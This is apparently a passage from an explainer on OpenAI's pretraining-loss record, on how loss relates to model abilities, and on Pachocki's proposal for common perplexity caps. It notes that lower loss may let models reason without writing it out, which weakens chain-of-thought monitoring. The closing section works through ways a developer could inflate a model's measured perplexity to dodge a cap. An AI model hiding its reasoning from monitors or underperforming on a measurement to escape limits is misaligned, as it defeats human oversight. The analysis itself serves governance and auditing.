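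gw does not claim that this account is certainly right, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. It has the advantage of explaining both the flat stretch and the steep fall. It also implies that the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The lower loss of the unreleased model shows that this had not yet happened by November 2026. Pachocki thinks that a wave of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, which would prolong the fall for a different reason.

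Two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss does not measure that ability.

### Doubts about the record

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible because the code sample is small. Every model predicts the same passages, so an unusually easy or difficult sample should shift all the losses similarly. The sample would create a false break only if it suited the 2026 models in particular.

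The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o more likely distorted the earlier part of the curve. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it probably splits the same code into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If it produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4 and made the later fall look more sudden. It could not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

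Recent models may also have trained on a larger share of code, which Raschka mentions as one possible source of gains. This would improve their predictions of OpenAI's code more than their predictions of other text, so the record may overstate the general improvement. Kaplan's published curve for Anthropic's models also falls over time, so the decline is probably not peculiar to OpenAI's sample, but the curve does not confirm the size of the acceleration.

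The larger difficulty is that OpenAI plotted the losses by date and did not publish the models' sizes or training compute. Raschka would like the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. More compute would then move a model along the existing curve, while a better recipe would put it below the curve, and the distance would give the multiplier. If gains depend on scale, that multiplier would still include part of the benefit of a larger run. To avoid this, Davidson proposes retraining with the new recipe at the old amount of compute and comparing the two recipes there.

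## What a given perplexity says about a model's abilities

OpenAI's loss record shows how well its models predict code. It indicates what they can do only if models with similar losses have similar abilities. Researchers can test this by comparing a small model trained for a long time with a large model stopped early, since the two may reach the same validation loss.

### Base models at the same loss

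*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints with the same perplexity from different points in the training of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At a given perplexity, models of every size were improving on much the same tokens. Loss on the other tokens had stalled, or had risen for a while before falling again. Perplexity also predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks well, and it predicted a model's behaviour better than either size or training compute did.

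Early in training, all the models learned to give more probability to grammatical sentences with made-up content. Only the larger models later learned to give such sentences less probability. The small models probably never reached a perplexity low enough for this to happen.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots task scores against loss. The main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on English and Chinese text. On each of 12 tasks, checkpoints from all three models lay along roughly the same curve, so models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size.

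On some tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On others, including the MMLU exam questions and a set of school math problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. Part of such a jump can come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the test with scores that give partial credit, and the threshold remained. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokenizer.

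Researchers also use the link between loss and scores to forecast a large model's scores. A scaling law predicts the model's loss, and a second curve, fitted to smaller models, converts that loss into an average score over many tasks. Scores on single tasks are harder to forecast. Suppose a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.20 and the best wrong option 0.15. A better model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.41 nats lower, but it picks the wrong option. Some recent work skips predicting loss and predicts accuracy directly from model size and the number of training tokens, for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

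### When equal loss does not mean equal ability

Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with the same loss can perform differently on later tasks. They trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text that was simple enough for a model to reach the lowest possible loss. Among models that had all reached this minimum, performance on later tasks varied with how long training continued after the loss stopped falling, the size of the model, and the training algorithm.

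Their explanation is that many settings of the parameters give the same minimum loss, and some of these lie in flatter parts of the loss surface, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Noise from small batches keeps moving the parameters, which tend to drift towards these flatter regions. Among models with equal loss, those in flatter regions did better on the later tasks.

This result conflicts with Du's less than it first seems to. Models of ordinary text never reach the minimum loss, so most still differ in how well they predict. Du's group also kept the text, tokenizer and architecture fixed, while Hong Liu's group deliberately changed how the models learned. Loss is therefore a good basis for comparing models trained with the same recipe, but a weaker one when the recipes differ.

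The largest exceptions come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan pairs the pretraining loss of several models with the finished product's score on AECI, a general index of capability. The table uses the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
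| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, write out their working at length before they answer. Their losses were almost the same as GPT-4o's, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

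These figures don't contradict the findings of Xia and Du, because both groups compared base models. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. Pretraining loss measures one prediction at a time on existing text, so it doesn't capture what a model gains by writing out several thousand tokens of reasoning.

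### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Most tokens are easy to predict. In program code, for example, the end of a variable's name or a closing bracket usually follows from what comes before. Because these tokens are so common, they strongly influence the average loss, although few of them reveal much about a model's ability.

Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a difficult piece of reasoning. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.5 in these cases, its loss on them falls by 3.91 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.039, for example from 0.800 to 0.761. A different model could get the same reduction by making every correct token about 4 per cent more probable, with no marked improvement on the hard ones, so the average loss alone cannot distinguish the two models.

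Small improvements in per-step accuracy have a larger effect on long tasks. If a proof requires 20 decisive steps and a model gets each right with probability 0.90, it completes the proof 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). At 0.98 per step, it succeeds 67 per cent of the time. This improvement lowers the loss on the decisive tokens by 0.085 nats. If those tokens make up a tenth of the text, the average loss falls by less than 0.01 nats, so an ability can appear quite suddenly while the loss curve stays smooth.

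### Pachocki's thresholds

OpenAI's researchers treated loss as a measure of intelligence long before they published it. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion of that model, quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's internal code. Pachocki now recounts which abilities appeared as that loss fell.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that models first became fluent in conversation. Below a loss of about 0.8 nats, they reached what Pachocki, the chief scientist, regards as transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics. The best-documented step came at about 0.76 nats. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and at that loss solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the staff's Slack channels, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速*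 (2026), a Chinese account of Pachocki's post.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He does not know what these capabilities will be and thinks current tests may miss them. At the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would release a model in this range about five to six months after GPT-6.2 Astra.

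The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects, as thezvi reports, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and this is a serious weakness. Du's group also found its thresholds only after training, but it could compare several models that passed the same threshold. OpenAI has one sequence of models, and those with lower losses also had newer reinforcement learning and better tools. The year of attempts at open problems helps a little, because the kind of test stayed the same while the models changed, but it does not separate the effect of a lower loss from the effect of the other improvements.

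Results from other companies could help settle the question, but only if their losses were measured on the same text. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has published Claude's loss on OpenAI's code, so we cannot tell from the proof whether mathematical breakthroughs begin near 0.76 for other models too.

The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is also hard to test because it doesn't specify which abilities should appear in that range of losses. Almost any impressive new result there could count in its favour. It would be testable if it included a list of tasks, drawn up in advance, with the loss at which a model is expected to manage each one.

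### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants to use loss to slow development at agreed points. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not train models beyond a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also asks for shared standards for evaluating models and for testing each other's safety arguments. Stanciuc notes that the proposal does not give a value for the first limit or a starting date.

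The choice of milestone follows from another finding. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI researchers reported in November 2026 that as pretraining loss falls, models get better at complex reasoning without writing it out. A lower loss would therefore make a model more capable but also make the main method of monitoring it less informative.

Loss is useful for this purpose because it changes smoothly and can be measured before the rest of a model's training. Pachocki adds that it works no matter how much of the development AI systems do themselves. A limit on computing power, by contrast, becomes looser as training methods improve.

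Developers would first have to agree on common units for perplexity. Claude's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that doesn't correct for this would bind Anthropic sooner (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI staff replied that the correction is easy and that OpenAI's proposal was not a detailed rule. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) also think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set for all the companies.

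### How much a limit could slow progress

If pretraining loss were limited, developers could still improve everything that comes after pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates how fast models improve in this way. Ivanov collected 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Each had a published score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

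Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text that appeared after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

where a, b and c are constants. Together, loss and date explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The constant c is the expected yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

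Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed perplexity was 52 per cent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent, which amounts to a gain of about 14 points over two years instead of 27. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or mixed material instead of code. This also weakens the criticism that newer models score well on OpenAI's series mainly because they train on more code. Restricting the sample to models from a single laboratory changed the estimate more, but it stayed within the margin of error.

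Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he is unsure about. The calculation covers a period when developers were free to improve their base models, and a cap would change what they work on. They could move money and researchers to reinforcement learning, so that scores at fixed perplexity rise faster. But the gains from reinforcement learning could also run out sooner without better base models, and the cap would then slow progress by more than half, so the regression doesn't support "at most".

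The sample also leaves out the switch from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 were reasoning models. OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to o3 brought a 22-point gain in about a year, with almost no change in loss. If the two indexes have similar scales, that was around three times Ivanov's yearly rate. Another change of that kind could cancel much of the effect of a cap.

Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn a current base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems despite the cap. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan objects that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make models more capable. He would rather track three measures together: general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

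Research on pretraining would continue under a cap. Developers could discover better methods without using them in a large run, then catch up quickly once the limit was lifted or someone broke it. Other companies could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They still favour the proposal as it stands, because even a temporary delay gives more time and a first standard could be tightened later.

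### Making a model's perplexity look worse

Developers normally want a low loss, but a cap would give them a reason to report a high one. Ivanov and Larsen et al. both give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing Z. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could do nearly everything else as well as before.

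A developer could make the same trick harder to detect. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68 and the cap is 0.75. If the developer trains it to give one token in 500 a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸, each of these tokens has a loss of 41.4 nats, and the average rises by about 0.08, to 0.76. The model now appears to comply with the cap, although its predictions for the other 499 tokens are almost unchanged.

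Making a model less confident can raise its perplexity without changing which token it ranks first. If one of two possible tokens comes next 90 per cent of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the average loss is 0.33 nats. Lowering that probability to 0.7 raises the loss to 0.44. Anyone who can adjust the model's output scores can reverse the change.

Auditors would probably catch crude versions of these tricks. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and datasets, then briefly train the model further to recover anything the developer had suppressed. Honest design choices are harder to judge. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, adopt an unusual tokenizer, or use text that worsens its loss on the test set for reasons unrelated to the cap. In the comments on his post, Davidmanheim concedes that deliberate sabotage on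 a known dataset would be easy, but thinks that most other plausible measures of capability would be even easier to manipulate.
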